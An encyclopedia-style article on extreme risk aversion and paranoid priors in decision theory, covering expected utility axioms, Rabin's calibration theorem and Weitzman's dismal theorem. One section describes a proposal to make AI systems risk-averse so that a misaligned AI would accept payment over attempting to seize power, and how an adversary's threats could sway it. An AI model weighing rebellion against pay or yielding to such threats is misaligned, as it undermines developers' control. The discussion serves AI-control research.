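# Extreme Risk Aversion and Paranoid Priors in Choices About Catastrophe

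## Catastrophic gambles and what consistency requires

Extreme risk aversion and paranoid priors are two explanations of why an agent might turn down a good option for fear of a remote disaster. Both are topics in decision theory, the study of how an agent, such as a person or a government, should choose when it does not know what will happen. On the orthodox theory, the agent weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest average. An agent can follow this theory exactly and still give up every ordinary benefit to avoid some loss, if it counts the loss as bad enough or likely enough. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such an agent makes a mistake and, if it does, what the mistake is.

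### States, outcomes and expected utility

Suppose an agent can take a gamble that nearly always gains 1 unit of utility but carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 units. Refusing gives 0 whatever happens.

| | Disaster (probability 0.000001) | No disaster (probability 0.999999) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble | −1,000 | +1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The columns are *states* of the world, facts that bear on the choice but that the agent cannot control. The entries are *outcomes*, the results the agent cares about. Each row is a *prospect*, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. These probabilities come from the agent's *prior*, which is how likely the agent considers each state before taking into account the evidence at hand. *Utility* measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent, and the *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of the utilities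 of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected utility is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × (−1,000) = 0.998999, or about 0.999. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximises expected utility with these numbers accepts the gamble.

The usual way to assign a utility to a disaster is to infer it from the agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she likes it exactly as much as a trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary (a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4), so only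 the relative distances between the options are meaningful.

A loss of 1,000 units therefore means that, when the odds are known, the agent would accept at most a 1-in-1,001 chance of that loss to get the gain.

### What the axioms require and what they leave open

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for ranking prospects by an average. They proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Under *completeness*, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Under *transitivity*, if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. (Someone who violates this axiom could swap A for B and B for C, then pay to get A back, ending where she began but with less money.) *Continuity*, discussed below, requires that a small enough chance of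 a bad outcome never settles a choice by itself. *Independence* requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts yields both preferences. People seem to give the 1% chance of nothing more weight when the alternative is certain, a small, everyday example of fear affecting how they combine probabilities and values.

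Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but a mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold isn't given any. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers choices like hers. From preferences between acts alone, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability function. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is closely related to independence and requires an agent comparing two acts to disregard the states in which they have the same result. He also required that an outcome be as desirable in one state as in another, and that the size of a prize make no difference to which of two events the agent would rather bet on. A more technical axiom serves the same purpose as continuity. It requires that when an agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided finely enough that replacing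 an act's outcome with a terrible one in any single piece doesn't change that preference.

These rules exclude one kind of fear, in which the stakes distort an agent's beliefs. Savage's axiom about prizes forbids her to judge a flood likelier than a fire when the prize is a dollar but less likely when it is a million dollars. She breaks no axiom, however, if she thinks the flood nearly certain whatever the stakes, or if she assigns the loss of a hat a utility a billion units below that of the status quo. The axioms fix how probabilities and utilities combine but put few limits on either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

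Calling a prior paranoid therefore requires a standard from outside the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism allows at least three readings of the probabilities: the agent's actual degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. A consistent pessimist may be open to serious criticism if her probabilities are supposed to track the evidence, but to none if they are only her degrees of belief.

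### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" is harder to define than it seems. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* begins with the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning in Austria. In a single year, 552 people died on Austrian roads, but few would have called that a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares several ways of defining the term.

The simplest definition, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, sets a threshold on the utility scale and counts any outcome at or below it as catastrophic. Whether the road deaths qualify then depends on whether one treats them as a single outcome or as hundreds. Ralph Keeney, working on public risk, compared risks instead of outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, he counted the one that could kill more people at once as more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million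 deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. His definition needs exact probabilities, which are missing for many of the dangers people most want to call catastrophic. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner required a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before.

Peterson's threshold is the most useful of these definitions for the gamble above because it requires only the utility scale. It also shows that expected utility theory gives catastrophes no special treatment. An outcome below the threshold is multiplied by its probability and added to the sum like any other, so a large enough chance of a modest benefit can outweigh it. Stefánsson notes that Peterson also proved that aversion to catastrophe, in this threshold sense, conflicts even with principles weaker than the full theory. Posner's definition, by contrast, could justify treating catastrophes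 differently. Stefánsson suggests that if they really are discontinuous with ordinary harms, it might be rational to handle them by some other method, which would require giving up the continuity axiom.

### Death, pennies and infinite losses

Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, one bad, one middling and one good, there are some odds at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble on the bad and good outcomes and the middling one for sure. If the bad outcome is death, the middling one is life as it is, and the good one is life as it is plus a penny, then the agent will risk its life for a penny at some small but nonzero chance of death. If the penny adds *g* units of utility and death removes *L*, the break-even chance of death is *g*/(*g* + *L*), which is positive for any finite *L*.

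Many people recoil from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using $10 instead of a penny, gives the standard reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries some chance of death. Stefánsson gives the collective version, in which a project would raise global GDP by 0.1% but add a tiny risk of human extinction. The reply shows that people do take such risks, but not that refusing them would be irrational.

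Some philosophers have therefore dropped continuity and kept the rest of the theory. *Lexical* theories rank avoiding catastrophe strictly above everything else, so that, roughly, ordinary benefits only break ties. The best-known theory of this kind formalizes the idea that policy should err on the side of caution, and *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* describes it as satisfying every standard axiom except continuity. But ties are rare, because almost any act changes the chance of disaster at least slightly. Ordinary benefits would therefore hardly ever affect the choices of an agent who took the ranking literally.

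Confining the exception to catastrophes is also harder than it sounds. Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that an agent who lets chances of small improvements make up for risks of small losses must let them make up for risks of huge losses too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found a flaw in his argument but gave a better proof. Roughly, it starts with a line of outcomes from a pleasant life down to a dreadful death, each only slightly worse than the last, and an agent who will trade risks and chances between neighbours. The agent can replace any outcome in a gamble with an equally good lottery that includes a risk of the next outcome down, and repeat this until the gamble includes the dreadful death. The chance of that death shrinks at each step but never reaches zero. An agent who keeps the proof's other assumptions can avoid this result only by refusing all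 such trades between some pair of neighbouring outcomes, even though the two barely differ. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz thought it difficult to say what one should conclude.

An infinitely bad outcome breaks continuity outright, and the oldest example is Pascal's wager. In the usual modern form, which Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out premise by premise, believing in God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome is finite. Rationality requires some probability above zero that God exists, and it requires maximising expected utility, so one should believe. The negative form moves the infinity to the other side. Let damnation have utility −∞ and let belief cost something finite. For any probability *p* above zero, the unbeliever's expected utility is *p* × (−∞) plus a finite remainder, which is −∞. The believer's is finite. (Pascal himself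 probably did not hold this version. Hájek and Jackson find it hard to square with his remark that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect.)

Assigning damnation a utility of −∞ violates continuity. Consider a gamble that carries some chance of damnation and otherwise pays a penny. The gamble is infinitely worse than the status quo if that chance is above zero, and a penny better if it is zero. Continuity requires some chance at which the two are equally good, but there is none. The infinite disutility is also a poor guide to caution, because a 90% chance of damnation and a 10% chance both have an expected utility of −∞, so the agent has no reason to prefer the lower one. If no available act brings the chance to exactly zero, all of them tie.

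Pascal's wager can also work with finite stakes, however, without violating any axiom. Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager has a finite audience, so there is a lowest positive probability that anyone in it assigns to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that person. The same holds for losses. If the firmest doubter puts the chance of damnation at one in a trillion, a loss about a trillion times as great as the burden of believing is enough.

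The finite version matters most for the rest of the subject. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines *fanaticism* for gains: for any probability above zero and any finite utility, there is some larger finite utility such that the small chance of the larger is better than the certainty of the smaller. One of its examples compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1-in-10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation but almost certainly saves nobody. The counterpart for losses is *negative fanaticism*, the view that one must accept any finite loss to avoid an arbitrarily small probability of a bad enough outcome. This is compatible with continuity, which requires that for any given catastrophe some probability is low enough to accept, because negative fanaticism requires only that for any given probability some catastrophe is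 bad enough to dominate the choice. There are serious arguments for and against the view, and a variant called Pascal's mugging, in which the evidence is a stranger's unsupported word rather than scripture, adds a puzzle about priors.

### When does refusing make sense?

An agent who refuses the one-in-a-million gamble gives up an expected value of about 0.999. For an expected-utility maximiser, refusing a gain of 1 for fear of a loss *L* with probability *p* makes sense only if *pL* is at least 1 − *p*. If the probability is one in a million, the loss must be at least 999,999, about a thousand times the stated loss. If the loss is 1,000, its probability must be at least 1 in 1,001, about a thousand times the stated probability. The agent can also justify refusing by raising both figures by smaller amounts. A loss of 9,999 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is just enough, and neither figure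 looks as extreme as the earlier ones.

An agent who refuses the gamble need not have an extreme utility function or an unreasonable prior. If the gain is a penny and the loss is a life, weighing the loss 999,999 times as heavily as the gain is hardly extreme. Someone with good grounds to distrust the one-in-a-million estimate might reasonably arrive at 1 in 1,001. But consistency alone does not rule out either problem, since the axioms allow nearly any utilities and nearly any prior.

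An agent can also refuse the gamble without either number. An agent who follows *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, compares −1,000 with 0 and declines, however small the chance of disaster. A milder rule, maxmin expected utility, suits an agent whose evidence supports a range of probabilities. The agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility across that range. If the probability of disaster ranges from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the gamble's lowest expected utility is −0.001, and the agent refuses.

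Fear of a remote catastrophe can therefore come from an agent's utilities, beliefs or decision rule, and its choices alone may not reveal which. The source matters to anyone trying to persuade the agent to accept a gamble. Evidence that the disaster is unlikely should reassure an agent whose prior was too pessimistic. An agent whose utility function assigns the disaster an enormous loss may accept that evidence and still refuse, because the probability is not low enough. For an agent that follows maximin, the probability is irrelevant as long as the disaster remains possible.

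## Risk aversion that comes from the utility function

If an agent maximises expected utility but refuses a favourable bet on a fair coin, the reason must lie in its utility function rather than a paranoid prior, because the agent knows the chance of losing is one half. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin used such bets to show that mild caution about small sums, applied consistently, implies extreme fear of moderate losses.

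### How a flattening utility function produces caution

*Marginal utility* is the utility an agent gets from one more dollar. If it falls as wealth rises, the agent's utility function is *concave*. Losing a dollar then lowers the agent's utility by more than gaining one raises it, so the agent refuses a coin toss to win or lose the same amount. Suppose an agent owns nothing and its utility is the square root of its wealth in dollars. A coin toss for $10,000 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, which is also the utility of $2,500. The agent would therefore give up the coin toss, which pays $5,000 on average, for any sure sum above $2,500.

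### Rabin's calibration theorem

Suppose a risk-averse agent turns down a coin toss that would lose it $10 or gain it $11, and would do so at any level of wealth. Few people would find this strange. If *W* is the agent's wealth and *u* its utility function, the refusal means that

*u*(*W* + 11) − *u*(*W*) ≤ *u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − 10).

The 11 dollars above *W* are worth no more to the agent than the 10 dollars below it, so a dollar in the first group is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar in the second. Marginal utility never rises with wealth, so the dollar at *W* + 11 is worth no more than the average above *W*, and the dollar at *W* − 10 is worth no less than the average below. Marginal utility therefore falls to at most 10/11 of its starting value between *W* − 10 and *W* + 11.

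Because the agent refuses the bet at every wealth level, the value of an extra dollar falls by the same proportion with each further $21. After 47 such steps, a gain of just under $1,000, an extra dollar is worth about 1% of what it was worth at the start.

A decline this steep limits how much utility the agent can gain from any prize. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give a short proof that divides wealth into blocks of $11. The refusal means each block is worth no more than the top $10 of the block below. Those $10 account for at most 10/11 of the lower block's utility, because the bottom dollar is the most valuable, so each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one below.

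Suppose the next $11 the agent could gain is worth 1 unit of utility. All its possible gains together are then worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units. The successive $11 blocks it could lose are worth at least 1.1 units, 1.21 units, 1.331 units and so on, so losing eight of them, or $88, takes away at least about 12.6 units. The agent must therefore refuse to risk $88 on a coin toss, however much it could win. Rabin's own version of the proof is slightly looser and gives $100.

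Rabin also tabulated the consequences of refusing other small bets. An agent that always refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for any gain. If it refuses to risk $100 only when the prize is $105 or less, it must refuse to risk $2,000 for any gain, and if the limit is $101, the figure is $10,000. Balter and colleagues recalculated the table with their tighter bounds. Each entry below is a prize that the agent will turn down on a coin toss.

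| Amount at risk | Always refuses $100 against $101 | Always refuses $100 against $105 | Always refuses $100 against $110 | Always refuses $100 against $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $415 | $483 | $601 | any prize |
| $1,000 | $1,107 | $1,918 | any prize | any prize |
| $2,000 | $2,491 | any prize | any prize | any prize |
| $8,000 | any prize | any prize | any prize | any prize |

This agent satisfies all the axioms and judges the coin's odds correctly. It is risk-averse only because the value it assigns to each extra dollar shrinks rapidly.

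### Does anyone refuse at every wealth level?

One reply to Rabin is that his premise is false. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, point out that refusing a bet over a range of wealth levels implies a minimum level of risk aversion, and they compare that minimum with estimates from people's behaviour.

Economists usually measure risk aversion by the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when wealth rises by 1%. Estimates are usually in single digits. An agent with $290,000 whose marginal utility falls to 10/11 of its value when its wealth rises by $21 has a coefficient above 1,000. An agent with the utility function *u* = −1/*w*, where *w* is wealth, has a coefficient of 2, and it refuses Rabin's $10 bet only if it owns $220 or less. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano conclude that expected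 utility theory is consistent with refusing small gambles, and that the paradox appears only for coefficients with no empirical relevance.

Extreme risk aversion follows even if an agent refuses a small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Balter and colleagues show that if an agent refuses to risk $100 for $110 throughout a $20,000 range of wealth, then at the bottom of that range it must refuse to risk $1,211 for $1 million. If an agent refuses the same small bet only when it has less than $300,000, then at $290,000 it must refuse to risk $2,000 for about $23 million.

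Palacios-Huerta and Serrano can answer that a sensible agent would not refuse the small bet across even that range. This protects the theory from absurd predictions, but then a flattening utility function cannot explain why fairly wealthy people turn down small favourable bets. Their answer shows that real people probably do not have utility functions shaped like that of Rabin's agent, but it does not show that his agent is inconsistent.

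### Gains and losses instead of total wealth

The theorem also assumes that the agent cares about its total wealth. Ariel Rubinstein objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require this, since they do not specify what the outcomes are. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj argued similarly. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises their reply as saying that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If an agent evaluates each bet by the income it brings, refusing the $10 bet fixes the shape of its utility function only near zero income. Rabin could not then combine its refusals at different wealth levels, because the agent never compares the value of an eleventh dollar across those levels.

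Other economists regard this as a break with expected utility theory in its usual economic form, because the agent's choices then depend on the point from which it measures gains. The agent can also miss out on money by looking at each bet alone. If someone offers it the $10 bet 10,000 times, it refuses every time, even though accepting them all would bring in $5,000 on average, with only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing money overall. An agent that considered its final wealth would notice how favorable the whole series is.

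Rabin thought the main cause of small-stakes refusals was *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to explain how people make risky choices. Suppose a person counts every lost dollar twice. On a coin flip, she refuses to risk $10 to win $11, because −20 + 11 is negative, but she accepts risking $100 to win $250, because −200 + 250 is positive. She requires the possible gain to be more than twice the possible loss, and this ratio does not grow with the stakes.

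Giving up expected utility theory does not solve the problem by itself. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to the theory. The argument fails for a loss-averse person because she measures gains and losses from her current wealth, whatever it is.

The dispute matters for catastrophes because economists often have to infer a utility function from small or medium gambles and then apply it to disasters nobody has experienced. If people refused those gambles because of loss aversion, a concave utility function fitted to their refusals will greatly exaggerate how much they fear larger losses.

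### A one-in-a-million chance of ruin

The utility functions that economists usually use for disasters are far less extreme than that of Rabin's agent. Most belong to the family with *constant relative risk aversion*, in which the coefficient defined above, written γ, is the same at every wealth level:

*u*(*w*) = *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln *w* when γ = 1.

An agent of this type treats a gamble on a given share of its wealth the same way whether it is rich or poor. Setting γ = 2 gives *u* = −1/*w*, and setting γ = ½ gives *u* = 2√*w*.

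Suppose the agent's wealth is 1 and it faces a probability *p* of falling to a small fraction *f* of that wealth. It can pay a share *x* to be certain of avoiding the fall. With *u* = −1/*w*, the highest price it will pay satisfies

1/(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*f*.

Now let *p* be one in a million. If the agent would fall to a ten-thousandth of its wealth, *p*/*f* is 0.01 and it will pay about 1% of its wealth. If it would fall to a millionth, *p*/*f* is 1 and it will pay half. If it would fall to a hundred-millionth, *p*/*f* is 100 and it will pay 99%, even though it knows the fall will almost certainly not happen.

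With *u* = 2√*w*, the same agent will pay only about two millionths of its wealth to avoid losing everything. It gives up just twice the expected loss. Other values of γ give these prices, as shares of wealth:

| γ | Fall to a ten-thousandth | Fall to a millionth | Fall to a hundred-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 0.0009% | 0.0014% | 0.0018% |
| 1.5 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
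| 2 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

A small change in γ greatly changes the last column, and all the coefficients in the table are within or near the range economists consider plausible. Someone who can't tell from ordinary choices whether an agent's coefficient is 1.5 or 2 doesn't know whether the agent should spend 2% or 99% of its wealth on the precaution.

These prices also assume that the agent faces only one threat. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck measured the share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to eliminate a particular catastrophe. The share rises when they account for other possible catastrophes, because those threats lower expected future consumption and so make each unit the society can save more valuable. Considering other dangers can therefore make a risk-averse agent willing to pay more to eliminate each one, even if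 its probability and size stay the same.

### Must catastrophe either dominate or disappear?

Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected utility theory and the tyranny of catastrophic risks*, present the contrast between these functions as a dilemma for expected utility theory. They consider social decisions such as climate policy, where the losses would fall on future generations. They argue that with a plausible level of risk aversion, even a worst outcome of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project, which they call the "tyranny" of catastrophic risk. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe's influence vanishes as its probability goes to zero, which they also consider ethically unacceptable.

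In the family of functions above, total ruin has a finite utility when γ is below 1, so a small enough probability makes the risk of ruin unimportant. When γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Then for any probability, however small, some fall in wealth is bad enough that the agent will pay nearly everything to avoid the risk of it. A standard textbook function can therefore produce negative fanaticism.

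The row for γ = 1 shows that the mathematical dividing line can be misleading in practice. An agent with logarithmic utility has no lower limit to its utility, so in principle catastrophe can dominate its choices. But it would pay half its wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million risk only if the loss would leave it with about 1 part in 10^301,030 of what it owns. No quantity of money, food or energy can be divided that finely. For any loss that could occur, the agent would pay only a small fraction of its wealth to avoid a risk this unlikely.

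Functions outside the family can avoid the dilemma, so that the agent neither pays absurd amounts to avoid remote risks nor ignores substantial ones. One example is *u* = −1/(*w* + *b*), where *b* is one ten-thousandth of the agent's starting wealth. This function closely resembles −1/*w* for everyday gambles, but it is finite at zero wealth. To avoid total ruin, the agent pays about 0.001% of its wealth when the chance of ruin is one in a billion, about 1% when it is one in a million, and about 91% when it is one in a thousand.

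Buchholz and Schymura would still say that the risk has no influence in the limit, but this is true of every function in the table for any fixed loss short of total ruin. Even with *u* = −1/*w*, an agent facing a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling to a hundred-millionth of its wealth pays only 0.01% of its wealth to avoid the risk. Catastrophe continues to influence that agent's choices in the limit only if the loss grows as the probability shrinks. The neglect objection is therefore the weaker half of the dilemma. Continuity requires that the influence of a fixed loss eventually fade, and it is hard to see why a public body should pay a noticeable amount to avoid a harm whose probability is arbitrarily close to zero.

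*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as insensitive to rare events and replaces them with axioms that combine expected utility with a separate criterion for avoiding unlikely catastrophes. Buchholz and Schymura warn in a 2010 discussion paper that most alternatives to expected utility also aim to make decisions more sensitive to such catastrophes, and so might let catastrophic risks dominate decisions even more.

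*Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility function for expected utility, and expected marginal utility, to remain finite even when extreme losses are unusually likely. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, an argument about climate change, depends on these expectations being infinite.

A suitable function is therefore easy to write down, but someone still has to decide how bad ruin is. Raising *b* from a ten-thousandth of wealth to a thousandth cuts the price of avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of ruin from 1% to 0.1%, but it barely changes choices between ordinary gambles, so observing how people insure their cars won't settle the value of *b*. With −1/*w*, how bad ruin is becomes an accident of the formula. For someone who starts with $1 million, ending with one cent, a hundred-millionth of that wealth, counts as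 about a hundred times as great a loss as ending with $1. Nobody has evidence that destitution works that way. The absurd price arises because economists have taken a formula that fits moderate changes in wealth and extended it to losses where they have nothing to check it against.

### Constant absolute risk aversion and a proposal for AI

An agent with *constant absolute risk aversion* treats a gamble over a given number of dollars the same way at every wealth level. Its utility function is *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*), where a higher α means more caution. Rabin's agent is close to this type. Balter and colleagues found that the curve behind their bounds has this form, with an α of about 0.0087 for the $10 bet. Because utility can never exceed 1, no prize is large enough to compensate for a moderate loss.

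Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that AI companies use this feature by training their systems to approximate this utility function over resources. A system with the wrong goals would then prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power. In the paper's main example, α is 0.01, and the AI believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of honouring an offer of payment. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would bring it unlimited wealth. The same AI would refuse to stake $70 on a coin toss for any prize. Forethought concedes that these preferences may look silly, but argues that an AI's attitudes to risk need not seem sensible to humans.

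α can be less extreme. At 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent to risk when about $1,000 is at stake, though the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million. If α is too high, the AI might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a much larger but less certain payment. The scheme also fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid.

Critics object that an agent like this would yield to threats. Suppose the AI with α = 0.01 already has $1,000. No amount of additional wealth could raise its utility by more than 0.00005, while losing everything would lower it by nearly 1. An adversary who threatens to destroy its resources unless it helps him therefore has far more influence over it than anyone offering a reward. If refusing him would raise the chance of ruin by even one in 20,000, the AI would give up any reward to avoid that risk. The problem gets worse if the AI cares about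 outcomes that can fall below zero, since its utility then drops exponentially with no lower limit.

Defenders of the proposal answer that the developers can also threaten to withdraw the AI's pay if it helps an adversary. Developers can watch the AI more closely than the adversary can and build a record of keeping their word, so complying with the adversary may be the riskier choice. This works if the developers can make the AI's losses depend more reliably on its behaviour than the adversary can. It is less convincing when the adversary threatens a harm that the developers cannot repair and would never threaten to inflict, because even a slight chance that the adversary would carry out the threat could then determine what the AI does.

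## Priors under which remote catastrophes dominate

The agents in the wealth examples knew the odds of ruin, but real agents usually have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from limited evidence. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that having to estimate this chance can itself make remote disasters dominate a decision, even if the agent starts from a prior that few people would call paranoid.

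### An unknown variance

A society is deciding how much to give up now for people who will live about two centuries later. Consumption today is 1, and *C* is future consumption after subtracting climate damage. The society has constant relative risk aversion with coefficient γ. Ignoring any discount for time, an extra unit of future consumption is therefore worth *C*^(−γ) times as much as one today. If γ is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much. When *C* is uncertain, the society should give up at most the expected value of *C*^(−γ) units of consumption now for each small, guaranteed unit later.

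Let *Y* = ln *C*, so that a deep fall in consumption is a large negative *Y* and the value of an extra unit of consumption is *e*^(−γ*Y*). If *Y* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the expected value of that extra unit is *e*^(−γμ + γ²*s*²/2). This is finite because, although an extra unit becomes exponentially more valuable as *Y* falls, the bell curve's probabilities shrink even faster.

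Now suppose nobody knows *s*. The society starts with a prior over *s* proportional to *s*^(−*k*). This prior has the same form in any unit of measurement, and raising *k* can make large values of *s* arbitrarily improbable. The society then observes *n* past outcomes and updates its prior by Bayes' rule. Its forecast for *Y* is an average of bell curves, one for each possible *s*, weighted by the probability of that *s* after the update. Most of the weight is on narrow curves, but the little weight on very wide ones accounts for nearly all the forecast probability of extreme outcomes.

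The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost exactly like a bell curve in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. Far from the mean, its density shrinks only as |*Y*|^(−(*n*+*k*)). The exponential *e*^(γ|*Y*|) grows faster than any power of |*Y*|, so the expected value is infinite. More data makes *n* larger, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite *n*.

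This infinity comes entirely from outcomes in which consumption falls far below the level at which everyone would have starved. With γ = 2 and *n* + *k* = 30, the contributions to the expected value shrink until *Y* falls to about −15, where people consume about one three-millionth of what they consume today, and grow only below that. With *n* + *k* = 300, they start to grow at around 10^(−65) of today's consumption.

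People often dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, and many theorists explain this with a separate principle of *ambiguity aversion*. Weitzman argued that, when potential losses are unlimited, expected utility theory implies this dislike without the extra principle.

### The value of a civilisation

Weitzman put a floor under consumption rather than propose that society pay an infinite price. He called the floor *D*, for death, and derived it from the value people place on their lives. Let λ be the rate at which someone demands extra consumption in return for a small risk of dying. Studies of individuals suggest a λ of roughly 100, meaning that a person wants about 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of present consumption. For the survival of civilisation, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

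With a floor, the expected value of an extra unit is finite for any given λ, but under the *dismal theorem* it grows without limit as λ rises, for any fixed *n* and *k*. No amount of data can make it independent of λ.

In his numerical example, a society with λ = 1,000 would pay about 83% of its consumption to eliminate a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With γ = 2, the share it will pay to remove a probability *p* is *p*λ/(1 + *p*λ), which gives these prices:

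| λ | Floor on consumption | Price to remove a 0.5% chance | Price to remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 1% |

The example stipulates the probability, so it doesn't use a fat tail. The price is high because 0.5% is a substantial chance of losing everything. For a one-in-a-million chance, the price is very low unless λ is enormous, so a society with a plausible floor pays most of its income only if the tail probabilities are also substantial.

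Weitzman believed that remote catastrophes could dominate the analysis of climate change. He averaged the upper limits from 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. After adding an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release, he estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, and stressed that these figures were crude. He did not think the same reasoning applied to every imaginable disaster. Astronomers, for example, know asteroid orbits and how often collisions happened in the past, so they can establish that the probability of a large impact is very small.

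### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the utility function because, with γ above 1, it would require a society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also argues that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is bounded, its expected value is finite even with a fat-tailed forecast. A thin-tailed forecast can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, since it may put more probability on outcomes that are bad but not extreme.

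Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that a limit replaces infinity with a number that may be huge and depends on where the limit is set. The table supports him, since multiplying λ by ten raises the price of removing a 0.5% risk from 33% of consumption to 83%. But this shows only that the right price is uncertain, not that catastrophe must dominate.

The climate figures are easier to attack. Nordhaus points out that Weitzman averages the upper limits from different studies, which would give a study with 10 observations far too much influence relative to one with 10,000. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to estimate that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 11°C of warming. This is an upper bound because past warming also released carbon dioxide, so the correlation in the ice overstates how much warming the gas causes. However, limiting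 the possible warming does not put a limit on the damage. Weitzman anticipated this kind of argument, noting that economists have no good way to estimate the harm from such high temperatures.

Nordhaus therefore looked at falls in output directly, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its peak shrinks as *c*^*a*, expected marginal utility is finite when *a* is greater than γ. He estimated *a* at about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as representative, he concluded that the dismal theorem would need a γ of at least 4, which is higher than people normally show. The threshold should be 3, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated. Using the estimate for the worst declines would lower the threshold to 2.4,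 close to the values economists often use, but that estimate is imprecise and its most extreme observations all come from Liberia. In any case, a country in economic collapse can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

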